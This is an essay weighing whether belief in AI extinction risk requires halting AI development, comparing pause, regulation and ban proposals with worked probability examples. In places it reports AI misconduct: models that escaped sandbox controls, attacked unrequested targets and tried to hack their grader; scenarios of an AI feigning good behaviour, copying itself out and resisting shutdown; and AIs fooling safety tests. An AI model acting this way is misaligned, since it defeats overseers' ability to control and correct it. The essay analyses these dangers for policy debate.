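# Does Belief in Catastrophic AI Risk Require Halting AI Development? The Cases for Prevention and for Reform

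## The question and the range of possible responses

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans, or that permanently and severely strips humanity of control over its own future. Many AI researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause one. Some of them think the only rational response is to stop building the technology. Others would keep building it under stricter laws, with outside testing, or at a slower pace.

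Researchers had argued about this question mostly among themselves until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast amount of text, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

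Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that concern was greater among more senior employees. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) combines Coxon's date with Hubinger's estimate, giving the risk as 10% "this decade". Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036, and Coxon gave no probability for 2030.

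Within about a day the thread had more than 110 million views. The obvious question was why anyone who believed this would keep building AI. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Coxon had expected the question, and answered that Anthropic's staff trust no one else to act responsibly and so feel bound to build the technology first. Many readers did not believe the researchers meant what they said. According to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, some reasoned that a sincere believer would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. These readers were making a crude form of the inference from risk to halt. They assumed that anyone who believes in the danger must want the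 work stopped, and concluded that researchers who continue the work cannot believe in it.

### What the researchers fear

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) describes it as systems that could outperform all humans across every cognitive task. Existing models already outdo people at many particular tasks, but no company has built superintelligence.

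Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and alignment research is the attempt to prevent it. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. In a small example from July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and specialists disagree about how much to conclude from the incident. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*,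 that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, for which better security practice may be the more attainable remedy.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. Amodei writes that it has begun across the industry, and that since roughly the summer of 2026 it has been the main cause of a drastic acceleration. Checking whether a model is safe takes people months, and the fear is that they may not have that long if a model designs its own successor.

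Together, these ideas give the usual account of how extinction would happen. A company trains a system whose goals differ from human ones, and self-improvement makes it superintelligent before anyone notices the difference. It behaves well while people can still switch it off, copies itself to computers they do not control, and gathers resources. Then it kills people because they are in its way, perhaps with an engineered pathogen, which Goedecke ranks as the most plausible method, or it kills them incidentally by putting the world to other uses. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

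Human misuse of AI, for example to make biological weapons, is a separate route to catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

Insiders' estimates of the danger, which they call p(doom), differ in the outcomes they measure and the policies they assume. Hubinger's figure is the chance that all humans die, while Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which includes many other outcomes. Hubinger's forecast also takes into account whatever he expects governments and companies to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, made a conditional claim instead. If people build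 superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Someone choosing between policies needs conditional estimates to compare the risk under each one.

### From carrying on to a permanent ban

One end of the range is to continue developing AI at the current rate. Some people who think AI is dangerous hold this view. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate on pausing AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, an essay that summarizes the debate, every participant thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. One participant, Nora Belrose, still argued against any pause. She wrote that research would move to countries that had not paused and to laboratories that cared less about safety, while careful researchers would lose access to the advanced models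 they need to study. She also thought alignment was going fairly well.

Reform covers the laws, outside tests, company rules and institutions that lower the risk while development goes on. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) describes a modest American example, the White House's voluntary review framework, which can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models.

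Pacing goes further by slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposed it four days after Coxon resigned, and added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as an employee, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on alignment.

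Under a conditional pause, development stops when a stated danger sign appears and resumes when a stated safeguard is in place. Hubinger argued for this in *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023). Under an RSP, or responsible scaling policy, a company commits to stop scaling up its models once they show certain dangerous abilities, and to start again only after meeting set targets for safety and security. It is hard to test whether those targets have been met. Testers can find out fairly reliably whether a model *could* copy itself to other computers if it tried, but Hubinger conceded that nobody yet knew how to test reliably whether it *would* try. He proposed leaving that part of the policy openly blank until researchers had such a test. Anthropic had adopted an RSP by then, but according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), it has since dropped its pledge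 to halt development if it cannot control the risks.

A plain pause is temporary and can begin without any specific sign of danger. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend it, because most signatories had wanted something either longer or more closely tied to evidence of danger. Coxon also suggested a plain pause. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

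A halt has no set date for resuming development. Rob Bensinger defended one in the 2023 debate. It appeals to people who think inspections could not safely determine when to resume, because they expect a dangerous AI to fool its inspectors or to be a threat even inside a test environment. Even so, *Pause For Thought* estimates that a halt would gain a few decades at most, because chips and training methods keep improving.

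A permanent ban rules out resuming altogether. Scribner lists one on superintelligence among the proposals before the US Congress.

This scale is only roughly ordered. A permanent ban on superintelligence could leave every existing chatbot on sale, whereas a six-month stop to all training would affect every laboratory at once, so the "milder" measure could cost a company more this year. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett makes the related point that regulation can vary in many ways besides how strict it is. Responses can differ in what they stop, how long they last, and who enforces them. The question of who enforces them causes the most confusion.

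### Where pause and regulation overlap

Regulation is one way to pause AI development, though people often talk as if one must choose between the two. Companies can also pause without a law, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, when both stopped some of their work after the hacking incidents and resumed once they had new safeguards. A government can regulate AI without stopping any work, for instance by requiring reports.

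A government can also pass a law that requires a stop. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Axios reported the day after Coxon resigned. The Straits Times describes efforts to suspend AI progress by law until federal oversight exists, which would be a conditional pause with Congress setting the condition. Stopping an AI company does not always require a new law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and Mythos later came back in a limited form with added safeguards. The order was compulsory, but it applied to finished models and did not stop anyone from training the next ones.

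The two also overlap because strict enough regulation becomes a halt, even if nobody calls it one. Barnett's example is nuclear power, where he thinks regulators grew so strict that plant construction nearly stopped for several decades. Hubinger saw this possibility as an advantage. He wanted governments to make scaling policies mandatory, and thought the best way to get a full stop, if people wanted one, was to write thresholds into those policies that are essentially impossible to meet. The same law could then be a reform or a halt, depending on how demanding the legislature made the thresholds, so a person who supports regulation has not yet taken a side on whether development should stop.

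### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Much of the argument in September 2026 was confused because people were answering different questions. The first question is whether the risk is real. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) calls AI extinction a story the industry has imposed.

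*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) disputes the charge that AI companies invented the danger. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey is good evidence that the worry is sincere and extends well beyond the companies, but much weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks and puts the risk at 10% to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

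The second question is what humanity should do if the risk is real, and answering the first does not settle it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had left the public with no idea what to do. That is a little harsh, since Coxon's thread did mention pacing agreements and a possible temporary ban, but it named no bill and no project to shut down. The participants in the 2023 debate all believed in the danger, yet they favored responses across the whole range. One of them, David Manheim, came away convinced that the vast majority of their differences were about predictions, not values.

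Unlike Belrose, who took the danger seriously but wanted nothing stopped, Newport rejects the extinction risk but still wants some work stopped. In an earlier essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he calls on the companies to stop developing one class of system, agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He objects to these agents because of the ordinary harm they could do.

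What one company or one person should do is a third question, and it depends heavily on what everyone else is doing. Scribner calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, because all of them would be better off if all slowed down, but one that slows down alone risks falling behind. The difference between what would be best for everyone to do and what one actor should do is even greater for an individual. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the companion website to Soares's book, describes an engineer who thinks everyone will probably die from superintelligence but that his own actions barely change the odds. He could vote for a halt and keep working at the laboratory without contradicting himself, though there may be something else wrong with doing so.

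Coxon and Amodei show how differently people can respond to AI risk even when they are close on the danger and not very far apart on what the world should do about it. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo. In an interview for ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon called Amodei's plan "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he had wanted. But Coxon had left Anthropic, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, while Amodei was still running it.

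## The argument from extinction risk to a halt, premise by premise

For a study published in 2026, researchers asked more than 200 people how individuals and societies might cope with the changes AI will bring. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the University of Montreal and founder of Evitable, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected that the questions assumed humans would still exist. Krueger (2026) expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless the world changes course, and thinks extinction could then be more likely than not. He wrote that preventing it must come first, because "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He mainly called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. He allowed that other measures might lower the risk, "but not to an acceptable level".

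Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Kraus (2025) quotes the book's thesis in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*: if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's companion website, calls a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president, also describes extinction as the default result of building superintelligence and wants a globally enforced moratorium "for as long as necessary".

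Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence by treaty. He called this "the only solution" in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He repeated the demand in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), which Time published two weeks after Coxon's resignation, and urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

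Miotti's ban covers superintelligence, while Krueger's covers any AI more powerful than today's. In practice the two bans may be similar. Yudkowsky and Soares say that preventing superintelligence amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely, because nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it becomes uncontrollable.

### The five premises

*Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI's home page, argues for a ban in two sentences: top experts say AI could cause extinction, and prohibiting superintelligence can prevent it. Stated in full, the argument needs five premises.

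1. If AI development continues, there is a credible risk that it will kill everyone.
2. That risk outweighs the benefits of continuing.
3. Governments can achieve a halt, and a halt would cut the risk.
4. Nothing milder would cut the risk enough.
5. The halt's own costs and dangers are smaller than the risk it removes.

Therefore, humanity should halt AI development.

The argument is valid if we also accept the modest rule that people should take an available option when it is the only acceptable one. The first two premises rule out continuing as now, and the fourth rules out everything between that and a halt. The third and fifth establish that a halt is available and worth its downsides. Each premise is necessary. For example, if regulation would lower the risk enough, a person could accept every premise except the fourth and have no reason to prefer a halt.

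Someone who believes in the risk has accepted only the first premise. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, takes the danger as seriously as almost anyone, and one of its members, Thomas Larsen, calls the present course a "really scary status quo". Yet the plan the group published in July 2026 is for a slowdown rather than a halt. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

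Defenders of a halt could reply that it is a mistake to believe in the risk and still reject a halt, and they may be right, but it isn't a contradiction. "AI may kill everyone" can be true even if "we should stop building it" is false, just as "this tumour may kill me" can be true even if "I should have surgery" is false. The patient might think the operation more dangerous than the tumour, or expect drugs to work. She already believes the tumour may kill her, but refusing surgery becomes very hard to defend only if her doctors show her good evidence that she is wrong about both the operation and the drugs.

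The claim that a halt is the "only rational response" can therefore mean two things. It could mean that anyone who believes in the risk but opposes a halt is inconsistent, which is false. Or it could mean that the evidence for the other four premises is so good that an informed person should accept them too. That would be a strong practical case for a halt, but it depends on the evidence for each premise.

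Krueger's remark about meaningless efforts illustrates the difference. It is a good reason to put preventing extinction ahead of efforts such as retraining workers, which would be useless to people who are about to die. But safety testing and regulation are also attempts to prevent extinction, so the remark is no reason to prefer a ban to them. His argument for a ban depends on his other sentence, about acceptable levels of risk.

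### Why the defenders think the benefits can wait

The main reason for thinking the gamble worthwhile is that advanced AI might cure diseases and save many people who will otherwise die. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the possible benefits. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* says it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and in it Yudkowsky recalls spending several years trying to build AI as fast as possible. They argue that humanity can take the time to do the job properly and have the benefits later, so the choice is not between now and never.

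One difficulty with a halt is that any cures superintelligence might bring would come too late for people who are dying now. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a rushed superintelligence would kill those same people. They recommend helping the sick in other ways, including biomedical research, AI that specialises in medicine, and preserving people's brains until doctors can revive them. They also point out that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to put their families in danger for the chance of a cure. They call it "madness" to accept that superintelligence would likely kill everyone and gamble anyway.

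Most of this depends on how large the risk is. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, the sick lose nothing if it is delayed. At a risk of 20%, there is an 80% chance that it doesn't kill them, and some of them might live because of it. A person who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and no higher figure, cannot simply reply that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". They have to weigh the lives it might save against the lives it might end, and formal models of when to build AI are attempts to do that.

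Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, rejects the gamble for a different reason, one that doesn't require such a high estimate. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), he recalls that before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead. Browne says AI scientists are reporting the opposite, that no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people is in sight. He calls preventing superintelligence outright the "common-sense response".

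The comparison is a good argument for demanding evidence of safety before building superintelligence. It is a weaker argument for an indefinite halt, because the nuclear scientists went ahead once they had their answer. The prohibition in the public statement that Browne signed in 2025 would likewise last only until scientists agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public consents.

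### Why they think a halt would work

To show that governments can achieve a halt, its defenders point mostly to hardware. Training one of the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the manufacturing. They expect that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a small city, so satellites can find them and inspectors can visit them. Miotti relies on the same facts, and would have member countries use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the treaty who tried to build superintelligence.

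Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban some research, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They admit that a ban wouldn't stop everyone, but expect it to slow progress, since most people don't want to break the law. They argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that humanity has controlled dangerous technologies before, and that the political obstacle with AI is that people don't understand the threat.

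Krueger would go further than monitoring. In *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain*, he proposes getting rid of the advanced chips and the factories that make them. He has little faith in a pause by the United States alone. In *Stop AI Now*, he writes that other countries would catch up within a few months, or a few years with luck, and that researchers can't count on solving the problem in that time.

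These arguments show more convincingly that governments could enforce a halt than that they would agree to one. They also hold only for a limited time, as their defenders stress. Yudkowsky and Soares based their assessment on the algorithms of August 2025, and say that a halt gets harder every month as companies install more chips and researchers find ways to do more with fewer.

### Why they think nothing milder is enough

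Defenders of a halt and supporters of reform disagree mostly about the fourth premise. The defenders give three main reasons for it, concerning timing, alignment and enforcement.

A pause is hard to time because nobody knows where the danger begins. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare human brains with those of chimpanzees, which are very similar but about a quarter of the size. Somewhere between the two, primates became able to walk on the moon, and an observer looking only at the brains could not have said where. AI might cross a similar threshold inside a laboratory, with no warning that anyone outside would notice. If so, a pause conditional on a danger sign would fail, because the sign might never appear or might appear too late.

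Some safety researchers want to keep building until the danger is clearer, so that they have more advanced models to study when the pause comes. Krueger replies in *Stop AI Now* that they would have to know how far development can go before catastrophe, stop short of that point, and make sure nobody disables the means of stopping in the meantime. He is not optimistic about any of the three.

Kraus questions whether there is a sudden break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares assume there is, but he finds that they never make clear why. If capabilities grow more smoothly, researchers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Kraus concludes that measures less drastic than a halt could be valuable, especially if superintelligence turns out to be fairly easy to align. Neither side knows whether there is such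 a break. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that every milder policy would fail.

Miotti objects that testing and export controls don't address the underlying problem, which is that nobody knows how to control AI vastly smarter than people. He cites Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. He adds that even if one brilliant scientist solved alignment, nothing would stop another company or country from building a superintelligence without using the solution. This second point is a strong argument against relying on research alone but a much weaker one against regulation, since a law could require every company to use the solution.

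The most detailed defence of the premise is Krueger's *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*. Krueger thinks stopping AI would be easier than regulating it some other way, though people often favour other regulation because they think stopping is too hard. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China that lets AI development continue in certain authorised directions, and goes through what the two countries would need to do.

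America and China would have to know where all the chips are, while factories make more. If a shipment vanished in America, China would have to trust that it was really lost. They would also have to agree on what the chips may do. If they allowed a fixed list of existing models to run but banned new training, people could still use those models to do AI research. Someone could also break a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. If the agreement permitted new models that passed safety tests, the two countries would need tests they both trusted. Krueger says there are no tests that could show an AI will not "go rogue", and each country could design its AI to fool the other's tests.

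A country that left the agreement would still have its chips and models, and might be able to turn them to dangerous uses within days. If the chips and factories no longer existed, it would have to rebuild them first, which would probably give other countries years to negotiate. This is the best part of Krueger's argument, because the speed at which a country can break an agreement matters however sincerely it signed.

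Krueger concludes that people who think the world needs international governance of AI have three coherent positions. They can believe that no international regulation will appreciably slow AI down, that a halt would work but so would something more nuanced, or that only a halt would lower the risk to an acceptable level. He thinks the third is most likely correct. These positions exclude the common view he set out to rebut, that a halt is too difficult and so governments should choose some other form of regulation.

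Krueger leaves out a fourth position because he deliberately sets political difficulties aside. A person might think that a halt would lower the risk most if governments agreed to it, that they won't agree in time, and that they might agree to something milder that lowers the risk by less. One reader replied to Krueger along these lines, arguing that mandatory safety standards could become law in time, while a hard pause had nowhere near enough support. The reader thought China and America were much more likely to monitor each other's safety testing than to give up making advanced semiconductors. The reader also argued that testing keeps development with companies that everyone can see, whereas a pause would leave it to rogue actors or secret projects. Krueger may be right that a halt is easier to verify, but that doesn't mean governments are more likely to agree to one.

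### What a halt might cost

The defenders discuss the fifth premise least. A halt needs somebody powerful enough to enforce it everywhere, and that power could be dangerous. Nora Belrose, who argued against any pause in the 2023 debate, made this objection in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She thought a global pause was unlikely to succeed, and that even a successful one would do more harm than good because enforcing it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. Such a tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, so saying that extinction matters more than ordinary harms doesn't answer her objection.

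Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's website that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology. National governments do have that power over their own citizens, but a ban covering every country would require more, and how much more depends on the method. Krueger proposes dismantling the chip supply chain partly to avoid mass surveillance. He used to think people had to choose between a government that spies on everything they do and terrorists armed with AI-designed bioweapons. He now argues that if the chips no longer exist, nobody has to watch how people use them.

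A halt would then mean giving up the chips. One reader of *Stop AI*, another of Krueger's essays, replied that dismantling the whole supply chain might do so much damage that society could no longer advance technologically. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments could shut down AI chips and leave those for phones and home computers mostly alone, which would do much less damage. This disagreement is about how chip manufacturing works, and a person's view of extinction risk has no bearing on it.

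The length of the halt also matters. In *What happens after we stop AI*, Krueger says we don't need to decide what comes next before stopping. He compares this to a house fire, which you put out before deciding whether to keep living there. He wants everyone to have a say in what follows, and would rather use the time for social reforms and better collective decision-making than for technical research alone.

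The fire analogy suits someone who can see flames. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20% is more like a homeowner who smells smoke, and who would reasonably want to know how much damage the water will do before flooding the building. A two-year halt and a fifty-year halt would do very different amounts of harm, so it is hard to judge whether a halt is worth it without knowing its length. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that monitoring cannot last forever and that humanity will need some other way out. One option they suggest is making humans smarter so that they can solve alignment.

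### Twenty per cent, given what?

People usually state the first premise as a single number, such as a 20% chance of extinction. But that chance depends on what people do about AI, so the number is incomplete unless the person giving it says which policy they are assuming.

Krueger told Henri Mattila, who interviewed him for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that extinction is more likely than not unless the world's governments change course. His estimate therefore assumes that policy stays roughly as it is. Yudkowsky and Soares say what happens if someone builds superintelligence with current methods, but leave open how likely anyone is to do so. Hubinger's estimate is unconditional, since it already allows for whatever he expects governments to do.

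Two people can give the same unconditional estimate of extinction risk for opposite reasons. Suppose one is 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone builds it this decade. The other is sure that someone will build it this decade, and thinks it has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Both would put the decade's risk at about 20%. The first should care most about whether anyone builds superintelligence, while the second might do more good by improving how it is built. Someone who expects governments to impose a successful halt might even give a very low estimate and still strongly support the halt.

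In an example with invented figures, extinction risk is 20% if AI development goes on as now and 5% under strict regulation. Governments could instead attempt a halt. If the halt holds, the risk is 1%. If it collapses into a secret race, the risk is 30%, which is worse than carrying on as now because developers are hiding their work from anyone who might have caught a mistake.

The risk from attempting a halt is the average of the risk if the halt holds (1%) and the risk if it fails (30%), weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the halt has a 60% chance of holding, the risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% = 12.6%. If it has a 90% chance, the risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

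| Policy | Extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 20% |
| Strict regulation | 5% |
| Attempted halt, 60% chance of holding | 12.6% |
| Attempted halt, 90% chance of holding | 3.9% |

Regulation is safer in the first case and a halt is safer in the second, though both cases assume the same 20% risk from carrying on. With these figures, a halt needs about an 86% chance of holding to be safer than regulation, but only about a 34% chance to be safer than carrying on. Between those two figures, attempting a halt is safer than carrying on but less safe than regulating. To answer the reformers, an advocate of a halt therefore has to show that it is safer than regulation, not just safer than carrying on.

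Krueger's arguments could change the result in this example. If dismantling the supply chain gave other countries years to respond to cheating, a collapsed halt might leave a risk of 10% instead of 30%. An attempted halt with a 60% chance of holding would then carry a 4.6% risk, slightly lower than the risk under regulation. If his doubts about testing were correct and strict regulation only reduced the risk to 15%, the attempted halt would be less risky than regulation even if its collapse left the original 30% risk.

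Regulation can also fail, and a fair comparison with a halt has to account for that. If regulation had a 70% chance of holding and left the full 20% risk when it failed, the overall risk would be 9.5%. The halt would then need about a 71% chance of holding to leave a lower risk. These calculations count only the risk of extinction. Someone who also gives weight to the benefits of AI, or to the danger of tyranny, would want a halt to lower extinction risk by some margin more than regulation does before choosing it.

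Krueger's word "acceptable" raises a further problem. Suppose a person won't accept any extinction risk above 1%. In the example, the risk is 5% under regulation and 12.6% under an attempted halt, so both exceed the limit. Finding regulation too dangerous is no reason to choose a more dangerous option. When no option is acceptable, it makes sense to choose the least bad one, and the 1% limit doesn't help identify it.

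Krueger's *Stop AI* contains a short version of this mistake. He divides plans into those for staying in control of ever more powerful AI and those for stopping AI from getting too powerful. He says plans for staying in control might work but are "nothing we can count on", so we should stop AI if we can, and he then says that we can. His conclusion also requires a comparison of how reliable the two kinds of plan are, because plans for stopping AI might also be unreliable.

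### When extinction is almost certain

The argument becomes much stronger if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that this is true no matter who builds it with anything like current methods, even a careful company working under strict rules. Inspections and reporting requirements would then save lives only if they prevented superintelligence or delayed it until people had much better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the first premise therefore comes close to implying that nothing milder than a halt is enough.

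Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that the risk is 99% if development goes on as now, 95% under strict regulation, 1% if a halt holds and 99% if it collapses. A halt with a one-in-five chance of holding would then carry a risk of 79.4%, well below the 95% under regulation. Any chance of holding above about 4% would make a halt safer than regulation, compared with 86% in the earlier example. Someone who believes doom is nearly certain can therefore think a halt will probably fail and still be right to attempt it. Most of the halt's downsides also look small next to a 95% chance that everyone dies.

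The argument for a halt depends mostly on the second part of their claim, that the danger is the same whoever builds the AI. Near-certain extinction on the present course supports a halt only if extinction would also be near-certain under milder policies. Someone who blames the danger on careless companies, for example, could think extinction 95% likely on the present course but only 5% likely under strict regulation. That person would be extremely worried about AI and still have a good reason to prefer regulation.

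Even then, a halt needs some chance of holding. And if people later built superintelligence by the same methods, the halt would only have postponed the deaths. This is why the length of the ban matters so much to MIRI, and why Yudkowsky and Soares look for a way to end it safely.

But few people share their confidence. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus finds this premature, because no one yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, or how the world will change before anyone builds one. The insiders whose warnings drew attention in September 2026 mostly gave figures between 10% and 25%. Those numbers are terrifying, but people who accept them cannot derive the fourth premise from the first alone. They need separate evidence that regulation, testing and a slower pace would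 leave too much risk.

### Rejecting the first premise

Some critics accept that certain doom would justify a ban, but they think the doom is imaginary. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, the blogger SE Gyges describes the argument that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and that the only rational response is therefore to ban it for a very long time or forever. Gyges rejects the premise and thinks the conclusion fails as a result. Gyges sees AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, "but perhaps more so", and thinks people should manage its risks much as they manage those of other sciences.

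One of Gyges's reasons is that computers can now take in what people mean and what they want, which they could not do ten years ago. Another is that modern AI needs enormous amounts of electricity. Researchers once worried that a program in somebody's basement would rapidly improve itself until it overpowered the world, but no current technology could do that on a basement's power supply. Gyges also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who believes aligning AI agents like today's is fairly straightforward and that ordinary research has a good chance of managing it within ten years.

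None of this is enough to dismiss the risk. An AI may understand what people want and do something else, as the OpenAI models did in July 2026 when they attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. The point about basements is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the recursive self-improvement that Amodei describes, which is happening inside large companies that have all the electricity they need. If Krueger is right that AI will surpass people in about five years, ten years of alignment research could finish five years late, and Millidge's optimism would then be a reason to slow down.

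Gyges's argument also has a logical gap, because refuting a premise removes one reason for a conclusion without making the conclusion false. Krueger, for example, thinks mass unemployment and the concentration of power would justify stopping AI even if extinction were impossible. Gyges also objects to a ban on separate grounds, arguing that campaigning for one makes it harder to win support for better measures, such as safety evaluations and rules about when companies may release a model.

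More importantly, Gyges is attacking the claim that AI will *almost certainly* kill everyone. The five-premise argument starts from a credible risk, which is much harder to deny. Someone who accepts Gyges's whole case against inevitable doom could still put the risk at 5%, and would then have to consider the other four premises. Gyges even supports one of them by noting that frontier research takes place at perhaps five companies. Gyges finds this reassuring because it leaves so few places to worry about, but it also means that a halt would only have to shut down those few.

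## Formal models of when to build

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking to build superintelligence. He finds that people alive today could gain from building it even if it were quite likely to kill them. If he is right, a 10% or 20% risk may not be enough to establish the second premise of the argument for a halt, that the risk outweighs the benefits of continuing.

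Bostrom compares AI development to a heart patient's decision about a dangerous operation. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which opponents of AI development often use. Without surgery, the patient's risk on any single day is small, but it accumulates. With surgery, he may die during the operation or gain many healthy years, and he may do better to wait if a more skilful surgeon is on the way. The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's title: "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He expects that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

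The comparison is limited in an important way because a failed operation kills one patient, who agreed to it, while a failed launch would kill everybody, including people who had objected, and would prevent all later generations. Bostrom deliberately leaves those generations out. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive today, and sets aside the impersonal view, which also counts possible future lives.

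### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). A successful launch would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

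Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is better than 40 years if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

By this measure, a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 140.

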